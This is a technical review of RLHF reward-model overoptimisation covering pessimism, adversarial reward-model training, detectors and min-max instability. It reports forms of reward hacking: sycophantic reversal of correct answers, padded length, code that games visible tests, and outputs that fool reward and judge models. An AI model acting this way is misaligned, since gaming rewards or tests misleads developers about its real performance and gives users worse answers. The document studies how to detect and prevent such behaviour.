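*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) combines pessimism with new labels. Each round's baseline is the previous round's policy. A separate "enhancer" policy searches for responses whose features differ from the baseline's in ways that earlier comparisons have tested least. A labeller compares one of these responses with a baseline response, and the result is added to the data. The main policy then maximises its worst-case margin over the baseline across a confidence set of rewards built from all comparisons so far. If that set contains the true reward, the new policy is at least as good as the previous one, by the floor argument above.

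The theory bounds regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over K rounds. For a linear reward with d features that scores whole responses, regret grows at most as κd√K up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round falls as 1/√K. The factor κ measures how flat the choice curve becomes at large score gaps, and is about 150 for gaps up to 5. No method can do better than order d√K, so the bound is close to optimal apart from κ. For rewards that score each of H tokens, the upper bound is κdH^(3/2)√K and the lower bound is dH√K.

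The experiments also used far fewer comparisons than these bounds require. One of the two reward models was a linear layer on a frozen LLaMA2-7B, which has d = 4,096 features. Under the bounds, an average shortfall of 1 would take on the order of d² comparisons, about 17 million, even leaving out κ and the constants. The experiments used 300 rounds of 32 comparisons, or 9,600.

The practical algorithm replaces the confidence set with a likelihood penalty, whose weight β is unrelated to the KL weight. It alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward model. GPT-4 provided the preference labels. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

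| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| PPO on a fixed set of comparisons | 49.2% | 67.2% |
| Online PPO | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| Online DPO | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| Jia's method, reward for whole responses | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| Jia's method, reward for each token | 57.6% | 72.4% |

The method scored highest on nearly every benchmark, although a method that distils the best of several sampled responses did slightly better on one reasoning test with Qwen2-7B. In an ablation, Jia kept the online data but trained the reward model first and the policy second, as in ordinary RLHF. Accuracy was much lower, and the drop was larger than when the enhancer was removed. This result is the most direct evidence here that the min-max step helps a language model.

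Jia's results are weaker evidence that pessimism prevents overoptimisation. The benchmarks test reasoning, knowledge and school mathematics, and none measures whether people prefer the answers. Jia also did not track the learned reward against a trusted one during training. A larger β keeps the reward model closer to an ordinary fit, and the best values were the largest that Jia tried, 0.04 and 0.1, so mild pessimism worked better than strong pessimism. With β = 0, the reward model failed to learn.

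### The charge of excessive pessimism

In the three-response example, the objective gives c the same low value whether c is terrible or better than anything in the data. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic pessimistic update is equivalent to giving the minimum reward to every state-action pair missing from the dataset. A policy trained this way is unlikely to find an unusual response that people would like.

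Critics also argue that the KL penalty makes extra pessimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that optimising the fitted reward with a KL penalty matches the rates that earlier work obtained with pessimism. In its experiments, this simpler approach performed about as well as more elaborate ones. The proof uses the fact that any policy that could be optimal under the KL penalty stays within a bounded ratio of the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover, to some degree, every policy that training could select.

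This is consistent with the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, where the policy has no KL penalty and can put all its probability on one overrated response. They interpret the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a form of pessimism, so the disagreement is partly about how much protection the penalty gives. With rewards between 0 and R, the penalty allows a response to become up to e^(R/β) times as probable as under the reference policy. For R = 5, that limit is about 148 if β is 1, but about 5 × 10²¹ if β is 0.1, which hardly restricts the policy. The guarantee also concerns the reward minus the KL penalty, whereas Liu and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward alone.

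Kang and Oh illustrate a possible drawback of giving up pessimism by comparing their bound with that of DR-PO, a method that optimises a fitted reward without explicit pessimism. DR-PO's bound depends less strongly on coverage of the best policy, but it also requires the data to cover every policy close to the data source in KL divergence.

Other researchers keep the pessimism but soften it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over reward models and replaces the minimum with

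−β log E[ e^(−r/β) ],

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If two equally likely reward models score a response 4 and 2, the result is 2.95 for β = 10, 2.57 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 0.1. It thus moves from the average towards the minimum as the KL penalty weakens. When the uncertainty is normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so developers don't have to tune the strength of the pessimism separately.

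The uncertainty still has to be estimated. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest score from an ensemble of learned rewards. This lowers an unfamiliar response's score only as far as the models disagree about it, but it can't detect an error that they all share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which selects the best of several sampled responses, subtracts a penalty based on the gap between the outputs of two networks. This penalises responses for being unfamiliar, even when there is no reason to expect a low reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then trains the policy without a KL penalty.

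How much pessimism lowers the scores of new responses also depends on the class of reward models. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, correctness and politeness, and the comparisons have established weights of 2 and 1. A response that is both correct and polite scores 3 above a baseline that is neither, even if nobody has compared such a response. Every reward model in this class that fits the data gives the same score, so pessimism doesn't change it. A large neural network could treat the combination as a special case, and some network that fits the same comparisons would give it the lowest possible score. The existing data then cannot show whether the new response is excellent or terrible, so someone has to label it.

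## Training a policy to find the reward model's errors

A pessimistic reward model gives unfamiliar responses low scores until someone labels them. An adversarial policy instead searches for responses that the reward model scores too high, so that developers can add them to the training data as examples of bad responses. Reinforcement learning can easily find high-scoring responses, but it is harder to tell which ones are bad, because a high score can mean either that the response is good or that the reward model is wrong.

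People could judge each response, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed, but then every correction requires a human label, as in iterated RLHF. A method without human labels needs other evidence that a response is bad, and its corrections are only as reliable as that evidence.

### Disagreement between two reward models

Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacks one reward model, r₁, and uses a second, r₂, as a check. In the controlled experiments, the two models differ only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. They fit the training comparisons about equally well, so their scores should differ most on responses unlike the training data.

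The reward described earlier, r₁ − λr₂, gives r₂ more weight than r₁. With equal weights, the attack would maximise the gap between the two scores among responses that r₁ rates above average, and could find responses that both reward models rate highly. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. If λ is 10, a response that scores 3 under r₁ and 1 under r₂ earns −7, while one that scores 1 and −1 earns 11, even though the gap is 2 in both cases. In an ablation, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the requirement of an above-average score.

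A filter then selects from the responses the adversarial policy produced during training. It keeps a response if r₁ scores it above the supervised model's average for that prompt and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level for the supervised model's responses. Each response it keeps becomes the rejected response in a new training pair. The preferred response comes from the supervised model, and r₁ scores it above average but below the adversarial one, so r₁ ranks every new pair in the wrong order. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

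Nobody checks the new labels, so the method works only if disagreement indicates low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 on the adversarial responses but only −0.05 on the supervised model's responses. Disagreement is therefore informative about quality when it is large, which suits a filter that keeps only extreme cases. It is less suitable as a penalty on every response during policy training, where it would mostly add noise.

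### What the attacks found

In the controlled setting, an attack succeeded if r₁ scored the response above average while the gold model scored it almost two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. An ordinary policy, trained for three times the optimal number of steps, succeeded on 1.3%. Its success rate rose only to 7.6% under a looser test, which required only that the two models rank a pair of responses in opposite order. Many of the ordinary policy's responses were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

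Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three published reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of about 50 pairs per model. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, which helps explain why a second reward model could expose them.

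Language models were less reliable than people at judging these responses. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses may fool judge models too. If so, replacing human judges with a language model could hide some of the errors the method is meant to find.

### What retraining gains and costs

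In the test with human preference data, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the new reward models, and the policies improved for two to three times as many steps as under an ordinary reward model. In the controlled setting, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly. The main benefit is therefore that developers can train longer without harming the policy, which matters because they cannot see its true quality and may stop too late.

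Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on the harder chat questions and fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on the easier ones. The small change is unsurprising because the added pairs involve strange responses that ordinary models rarely write.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses are too similar to one another, so a reward model trained on many of them overfits. Running the same attack for longer would not solve that problem.

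The whole procedure took 672 hours on A100 GPUs, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Training a reward model took 32 hours and training a policy took 192, so the total corresponds to three reward models and three policies (two of them adversarial). It therefore seems to leave out the second reward model that each attack needs.

### Responses made worse on purpose

Another way to get a reliable label is to start from a response of known quality and damage it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply this idea to reward models and to the models that rank search results. A misspelled copy of a response should not outscore the original, and neither should a copy with an unrelated sentence inserted. Their training therefore adds a penalty proportional to

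max(0, r(x, damaged copy) − r(x, original))²,

which is zero unless the damage raises the score.

The combined method uses random edits to letters and words, inserted sentences, and token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients. It also shifts the text's numerical representation slightly in the direction that most increases the preference loss and trains on the shifted version as well, so each update includes a small min-max problem. None of the four techniques requires an adversarial policy.

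Tamber and colleagues then attacked the trained reward models. In the first three rows of the table, a search edited a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one or the search reached 512 steps. The average number of steps counts each failure as 512. In the last row, an attack succeeded if an inserted sentence raised the preferred response's score.

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Combined training |
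|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 93.3% (98 steps) | 62.7% (276 steps) |
| Token swaps chosen by gradients | 95.3% (94 steps) | 64.7% (272 steps) |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% (49 steps) | 97.0% (83 steps) |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The word substitutions, which were not part of the training, still succeeded almost every time but took longer. Training against one kind of damage often gave little protection against another, so Tamber and colleagues combined several.

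The trained reward models also led to somewhat better policies. Across 1,774 prompts, a judge model preferred the policy trained on the combined reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy trained on an ordinary one in 39.9%. With a weaker KL penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The policies trained on the combined reward model stayed closer to the reference policy. A reward model with stronger adversarial training gave similar results even though it predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the ordinary one, so the gain did not come from better accuracy on ordinary pairs.

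This method's labels are more reliable than Adv-RM's, but it covers a narrower range of responses because each damaged copy stays close to an existing response. A policy can exploit the reward model with fluent text unlike anything in the data, such as a confident answer with invented facts. Tamber and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

### A detector that reads the reward model's activations

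In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate network, the Auditor, to recognise the reward model's errors. The Auditor takes the reward model's activations just before the final score and estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good. It and an adversarial policy, the Hacker, train against each other. The Hacker receives a reward for high scores and for responses that the Auditor accepts as genuine.

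The Auditor's positive examples are preferred responses from the original comparisons, which Beigi and colleagues also check with measures specific to each task. The negative examples come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses may be good. To choose among them, the method compares each with the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt and computes

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the Hacker's response and the preferred response match in the direction their activations differ from the rejected response's, with 1 meaning the same direction. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response 2 and the Hacker's response 4, then G is 2. With a C of 0.9, S is 0.2, but with a C of 0.1, S is 1.8 and the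 Hacker's response is likely to become a negative example.

This rule treats a response as bad if it scores very highly for an unusual reason, but an excellent response of a new kind could also do that. Beigi and colleagues tested three known forms of reward hacking, so their results show little about how often the Auditor would suppress an unexpected improvement.

After this stage, developers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward r · A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability and γ is 2 or 3. At γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, while one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The scores must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it.

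The evaluation covered sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needless length, and code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of programming problems for which the model's code passed hidden tests.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Test gaming | Problems solved |
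|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

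Adv-RM's two reward models share the biases of their training data, which may explain why Adv-RM reduced these errors less than it reduced gibberish. If annotators tend to prefer agreement, for example, both reward models will learn to reward it, and they will not disagree. The Hacker does not rely on such disagreement. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced all three forms of hacking more than Adv-RM did, but it also reduced helpfulness somewhat.

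Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining improvement to the Auditor, arguing that a policy can eventually exploit a retrained reward model, while the Auditor checks every response during training. But the Auditor is also fixed during this training, so a policy could learn to exploit it too. Having trained the Auditor against the Hacker should make this harder, but only for the kinds of deception that the Hacker found.

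The classifier's accuracy also depends on the test. Among high-scoring responses, it misclassified about 4% to 9% of genuine and exploitative ones, but the genuine responses came from the same pool as its positive training examples. In a separate evaluation, it rated a random genuine response above a random exploitative one 82% of the time (chance is 50%). This fell to between 55% and 62% when Beigi and colleagues trained it on coding and tested it on the other two problems, or the reverse.

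The attacks transferred more readily. A Hacker trained only on code gaming was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%. Developers who know about one weakness therefore cannot assume that the policy will exploit only that weakness, or that an Auditor trained on that weakness will detect others.

### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble uses several reward models and no adversarial policy. The policy trains on the models' average score, or on that average minus a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. In the table above, averaging came within about 2 points of Adv-RM on sycophancy and 4 on test gaming, but it produced a clearly less helpful policy. For Llama-2-7B, the two methods were almost equal on sycophancy, at 51.9% and 51.4%. Each extra reward model would take about 32 processor hours in Bukharin and colleagues' set-up, compared with 448 for their two adversarial rounds.

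RRM, another inexpensive method, borrows responses from other prompts. A polished answer about tax law doesn't answer a question about pasta, so developers can label the pair without a human or a second reward model. Such pairs teach the reward model not to rely on style alone. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor in their policy-training tests, although policies trained under Adv-RM remained stable for longer. RRM's borrowed responses never succeeded as attacks on the original reward model, so its benefit shows that an example can improve a reward model that already ranks it correctly. The two methods correct different errors, and developers could use both.

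*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) corrects a reward model's errors without retraining. A typical reward model computes its score as w · h, where h is the list of final activations for a response and w is a fixed list of weights, called the reward head. From matched pairs of good and deceptive responses, HARVE selects the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. For each type of error, it averages the difference in h between the deceptive and good responses to get a direction. It then multiplies the part of w that lies along these directions by α and subtracts the result from w.

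Suppose w is (2, 1) and the second number is the weight on unsupported confidence. With α = 1, the new weights are (2, 0), and the reward model ignores that feature. With α = 1.25, they are (2, −0.25), and the reward model penalises it. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50 across eight reward models, so every edit reversed the feature's effect instead of just removing it.

The eight reward models preferred the good response 62% of the time on average before editing and 86% afterwards, on the types of error that the edits targeted, such as fake legal authority or missing caveats. Fine-tuning the models instead on the same examples mixed with general preference data reached 70%. Editing made three of the eight slightly worse on other types of error. It raised average accuracy on a separate benchmark from 56.4% to 61.7%, but one reward model accounted for about half of this gain,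 and Liu and colleagues had used that benchmark when choosing α.

These results don't show whether HARVE works better than Adv-RM, RRM or ensembles, because the methods were not evaluated on the same test and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on an edited reward model. HARVE also solves a different part of the problem, since it corrects errors that someone has already discovered. It needs labelled examples of each error, which an adversarial policy could supply.

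### Letting the reward model label the responses

SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, uses the reward model itself to label the policy's responses, without a second reward model or an Auditor. The reward model labels a response good if its score is above the average the model predicted, and bad otherwise. A filter drops responses that score too close to that average, but it loosens during training. With the published settings, a response must at first score at least about 1.1 points above or below the predicted average, and from halfway through training the filter keeps every response.

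The method relies on the policy to supply useful examples. Wang and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, ordinary reward maximisation supplies such examples by raising the reward model's loss.

The first condition is that a step towards higher reward increases the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses. This is plausible once overoptimisation has begun, but it can fail earlier. Suppose a policy gives two responses, A and B, equally often. The reward model correctly scores A at 2 but scores B at 0 when it deserves 1, so the average squared error is 0.5. As training moves the policy towards A, the error falls towards zero, even though the reward model still underrates B. Adv-RM's experiments also suggest that ordinary reward maximisation is a weak adversary, since it produced ranking errors on only 7.6% of test prompts even after excessive training.

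The second condition requires the loss to grow at least in proportion to this squared error. But the loss contains only the reward model's scores, so a confident mistake can reduce it. Suppose the predicted average is 0 and the policy switches from a response that scores 1 to one that scores 3, when both should score −1. The squared error rises from 4 to 16, but the loss for a single response on the good side, log(1 + e^(−r)), falls from 0.31 to 0.05.

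The full loss has another term, the squared difference between the predicted and actual average scores. This term grows when the policy's scores rise, by the same amount whether or not the higher scores are correct. In the algorithm, it also updates only the predicted average, not the scores. The condition could therefore hold without providing any information about the reward model's mistakes.

The third condition, which is the easiest to satisfy, is that the KL penalty grows more slowly than the loss. At the reference policy, a very small change adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the condition holds there if the other two do. Once the policy has moved away from the reference, it depends on the strength of the penalty and on an unknown constant from the second condition.

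The rest of the proof is short because the second and third conditions together imply that the loss minus the KL penalty increases. Wang and colleagues do not measure any of the three quantities during training, so the evidence for the claim must come from their benchmark results.

| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
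| SAVE, policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE, policy trained with GSPO | 76.5% |
| SAVE, policy trained with RLOO | 76.8% |
| SAVE, policy trained with GRPO | 77.3% |

The SAVE results in the table use Qwen3-4B as the policy, and GSPO, RLOO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms. Training the policy improves SAVE's score by 0 to 0.8 points over keeping it frozen. About two thirds of the 0.8-point gain comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. With a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B, the best result was 76.7%, compared with 76.4% when the policy was frozen. Training the policy may help a little, but most runs provide weak evidence that it learns to find the reward model's errors.

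The improved reward model helped train better policies. A new Qwen3-4B policy trained with it won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult instructions. A policy trained with the original reward model won 30.2%, and the model before any reinforcement learning won 31.9%. A language model judged the comparisons.

### Whether self-labelling entrenches mistakes

SAVE labels a strongly overrated response as good, so it trains the reward model to score that response even higher. It uses no independent evidence that could correct such a confident mistake. It can still make scores more consistent, for example by training the reward model to score a borderline response like similar ones that it scores correctly.

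Wang and colleagues tried two simpler forms of self-labelling. One used the actual average score of each group of responses as the dividing line instead of a learned prediction, and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.6%. A likely reason is that some responses always score below their group's average, even if all are good, so the reward model learns distinctions that do not exist. With a learned prediction, a whole group can fall on one side of the line, and SAVE then skips it.

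The other form paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group, and accuracy stayed at about 76%. In one example, the policy's answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" were both correct but scored 7.47 and 7.72, so the pairing would have trained the reward model to widen a meaningless gap. SAVE treated both answers as good because they scored above the predicted average of 5.38. But it would also treat a wrong answer that scored 7.5 as good.

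SAVE changes the reward model's main weights very slowly, which may limit the damage from wrong labels. Even so, the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences fell from 68.4% to 67.5% with the smaller policy, and rose only to 68.6% with the larger one. Average accuracy can also rise while confident mistakes become worse. A direct test would be to collect responses that the original reward model overrates, have people label them, and check whether their scores rise or fall during SAVE training.

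### Does iterated RLHF already play this game?

Dann and colleagues base their view of iterated RLHF as the error game on an analogy with learned simulators. High average accuracy does little to protect a simulator from exploitation, because a policy can exploit a single rare error if it can return to it repeatedly. The relevant measure is the simulator's largest error in valuing any policy.

They prove that this largest error is at most a constant times the highest total reward a policy could earn if its reward at each step were the simulator's error there. Developers can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for a simulator's weak points, if they can measure its errors. They then collect real data at those points, retrain the simulator and search again.

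For RLHF, Dann and colleagues replace the simulator with the reward model and the error measurement with human feedback. The analogy is loose because the policy in RLHF maximises the reward model's score instead of its error. Suppose a reward model scores three responses at 4, 3 and 1 when they deserve 4, 1 and 5. A policy that maximises the score gives the first response, and people confirm that the score is right. A policy that maximises the error gives the third response, the best of the three, which people would never see under the first policy.

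Dann and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference matters. On four simulated control tasks, they compared data from a policy that sought out the simulator's errors with data from one that pursued reward. They then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting simulators and tested them in the original environments. The policies from simulators built on error-seeking data were nearly optimal on all four tasks, while those from simulators built on reward-seeking data failed on three. However, the two setups also used different training losses for the simulator. The reward-seeking policy also pursued the true reward instead of a learned one, so it was less likely to run into overrated behaviour than a policy in RLHF would be.

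In language, a policy trained only to find errors, with no other limit, may find the largest ones in gibberish that no useful policy would write, and labeling that gibberish would waste people's time. Adv-RM avoids some of this waste by searching only among responses that the reward model scores above average, which a policy trained on those scores is likely to produce. This restriction also excludes good responses with low scores, such as the third one in the example, so people still need to label some low-scoring responses to find them.

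## Why training both sides together is unstable

Most adversarial methods train the policy and the reward model at the same time or in alternation. When gradient descent trains a single model, a small enough step lowers the loss, so training makes progress until no small step helps. The policy and the reward model have opposing objectives, so there is no shared loss to lower. A step that helps one harms the other, and both can keep changing without getting closer to a solution.

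### Circling a saddle point

The simplest example is

min over x, max over y: xy.

The saddle point is at x = 0 and y = 0, because neither player can change the product while the other stays at zero. The derivative is y with respect to x and x with respect to y. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, then

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding these, the cross terms cancel and leave

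x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore moves the pair away from the saddle point. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps, and the pair circles the saddle point once every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. A thousand steps of size 0.01 turn the pair through about the same total angle and multiply the distance by 1.05. If the players take turns, so that y's update uses the new x, the pair circles at a roughly constant distance.

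Adding a quadratic penalty of weight 0.1 for each player changes the objective to xy + 0.05x² − 0.05y². The updates become x_new = 0.99x − 0.1y and y_new = 0.99y + 0.1x. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so 100 steps shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value. If only one player had the penalty, the distance would neither grow nor shrink in the long run.

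### The same cycle with two responses

Suppose a policy answers A with probability p and B otherwise, and the demonstrations contain A and B equally often. Let g be the score of A minus the score of B. The objective of the discrimination game is then

J(π, r) − J(demo, r) = (p − ½)g,

which is xy under other names. The policy raises p when A scores higher, and the reward model lowers g when the policy answers A too often. With steps of 0.1 in both p and g, a policy that starts at 70% A behaves like this:

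| Step | Probability of A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 16 | 49% | −0.22 |
| 32 | 27% | 0.01 |
| 47 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 63 | 77% | 0.00 |

At step 16 the policy almost matches the demonstrations, but the reward model has been lowering A's score, so B now scores higher and the policy keeps moving towards B. By the time the reward model has lowered B's score, the policy has overshot, and it turns back towards A. This cycle repeats, and each swing is larger than the last.

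The usual RLHF penalties can damp this cycle. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, a KL penalty with β = 0.025 has the same curvature near the balance point as a quadratic penalty of weight 0.1. A preference loss with weight 0.4 also has the same curvature there if people choose each answer half the time. But if the reference policy or the comparisons favour A, the penalties also change where training settles, so the final policy no longer matches the demonstrations.

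### Other causes of instability

Rotation occurs even when both players know their gradients exactly. Joint training of language models has five further problems.

Joint training is unstable partly because the policy's reward changes during training. In ordinary RLHF, a rising score means that the policy is doing better by a fixed standard. In joint training, the score can also rise because the reward model has become worse. Fanconi and colleagues point out that a discriminator accuracy near 50% can likewise mean either that the policy has caught up with the expert or that the discriminator has failed. They could distinguish these cases only by tracking accuracy on held-out questions. When they scored the reasoning more finely, the learned reward more often rose without a lasting gain in accuracy.

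A reward model that trains only on the latest responses may also stop penalising bad responses that it used to mark down. Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, returning to old ones after the critic had stopped penalising them.

Training can also become unstable when one player is too strong relative to the other. A discriminator that learns too slowly gives noisy rewards that the policy can exploit. One that is too strong can give all the policy's responses nearly the same low score. This is a problem for algorithms such as GRPO that learn from differences within a group of responses, because a little noise is then enough to reorder the scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy problem by shrinking the spread of the scores in each group while leaving the teacher's advantage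 over the student almost unchanged.

Suppose each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If one response's true score is 0.1 higher than another's, it will be ranked higher 92% of the time, but if the gap is only 0.01, this falls to 56%. Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With a group of two, it therefore makes equally large updates in both cases, even though the second ranking is little better than chance.

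Text adds another source of noise because words are discrete, so the policy's gradient has to come from sampled responses and their scores. An image generator, by contrast, can receive a gradient directly from the discriminator, because a small change in a pixel changes the score slightly. In the penalised version of the xy game, random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in each gradient would keep the players typically 1.4 from the saddle point, however long they trained. Steps of 0.01 would reduce this distance to about 0.3 but would take roughly five times as long to do so. Fanconi and colleagues blame this kind of noise for the poor results of their token-level rewards, since scoring every token gives the critic more chances to be wrong.

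Finally, a solution may not exist. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) notes that the minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point only for convex-concave objectives. A policy's average score is linear in its probabilities, but training changes network weights, and the score need not be concave in those. Even with two responses, A and B, the probability of A is typically a logistic function of some weight, a function that curves upwards on one side of zero and downwards on the other.

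Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a small example without a saddle point:

min over x, max over y: (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1.

Suppose two players choose positions x and y on a line segment, where the first wants to minimize the distance between them and the second wants to maximize it. No fixed pair of positions is stable, because the second player always prefers the end farther from x, and the first then wants to follow. The game does have a solution in mixed strategies, in which the second player chooses each end half the time and the first stays in the middle. Similarly, a game between two networks may have a mixed-strategy solution that gradient steps on a single pair of networks never reach.

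### Instability, intractability and cost

Instability is a property of a training procedure. For example, the xy game is trivial to solve, but simultaneous gradient steps diverge on it. Instability is different from computational intractability, which means that no efficient algorithm solves every case of a problem. A stable method for a tractable problem can still take a lot of compute.

The main intractability result comes from Daskalakis and colleagues, who studied smooth objectives without assuming convexity or concavity. They proved that deciding whether such a problem has even an approximate saddle point is NP-hard. They therefore considered an easier target, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a pair always exists when δ is small enough given ε and the objective's curvature, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete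 problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm.

They also proved a lower bound that does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD. For min-max problems, an algorithm that can only query the objective's values and gradients can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For plain minimisation, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to L/ε, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change.

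This proof has limited relevance to RLHF because it restricts the two players jointly, so that one player's choice affects what the other may do. In RLHF the restrictions are usually separate, with the KL limit applying only to the policy and the requirement to fit the comparisons applying only to the reward model. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that under joint restrictions even a bilinear objective such as xy can be hard when the players have different constraints.

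In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the local problem remains PPAD-hard when the players have separate constraints, with each free to choose every coordinate between 0 and 1. They relate this hardness to the lack of any quantity that every step improves, which is also why the players tend to cycle. Since nonconvex minimisation usually works, they consider computational hardness a more fundamental explanation than nonconvexity for the difficulty of training adversarial networks.

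That explanation may hold for some networks, but the theorem does not establish it for language models. The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses objectives built to encode networks of logic gates, so a real training objective could be far easier. Training can also produce a useful policy without reaching an equilibrium, and developers usually stop when held-out performance is best. Jia calls the constrained min-max problem "generally intractable" with neural networks, but trains both models with alternating gradient steps and gets good results.

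Joint training took longer than ordinary training in both Cai and colleagues' RARO and Adv-RM, but the extra time can be modest and is not evidence of instability. A RARO training step took 310 seconds on Countdown, compared with 270 for ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer checker, and 330 seconds on mathematics problems, compared with 250. RARO also needed more steps on Countdown because the critic first had to learn to distinguish the answers. Adv-RM took about three times as long as ordinary RLHF, mostly because it trains several models.

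### Letting one player learn faster

Some games converge if one player learns faster than the other. Consider

min over x, max over y: −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4.

If y stays at zero, x gains by moving away from zero, so the origin is not a saddle point of this game. But if y always plays its best response, 4x, the objective becomes 3.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. The origin is therefore a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, equilibrium. With small steps, the players move away from it if they learn at equal speeds and converge to it if y learns more than twice as fast as x.

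*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) generalises this example. An equilibrium is strict if the curvature there is not zero. Training that starts near a strict equilibrium can fail to converge when both sides learn at the same speed, but some finite difference in speed is enough to make it converge. The equilibrium of the xy game is not strict because the game has no curvature for y, which would increase without limit in response to any positive x, and no ratio of speeds makes the game converge.

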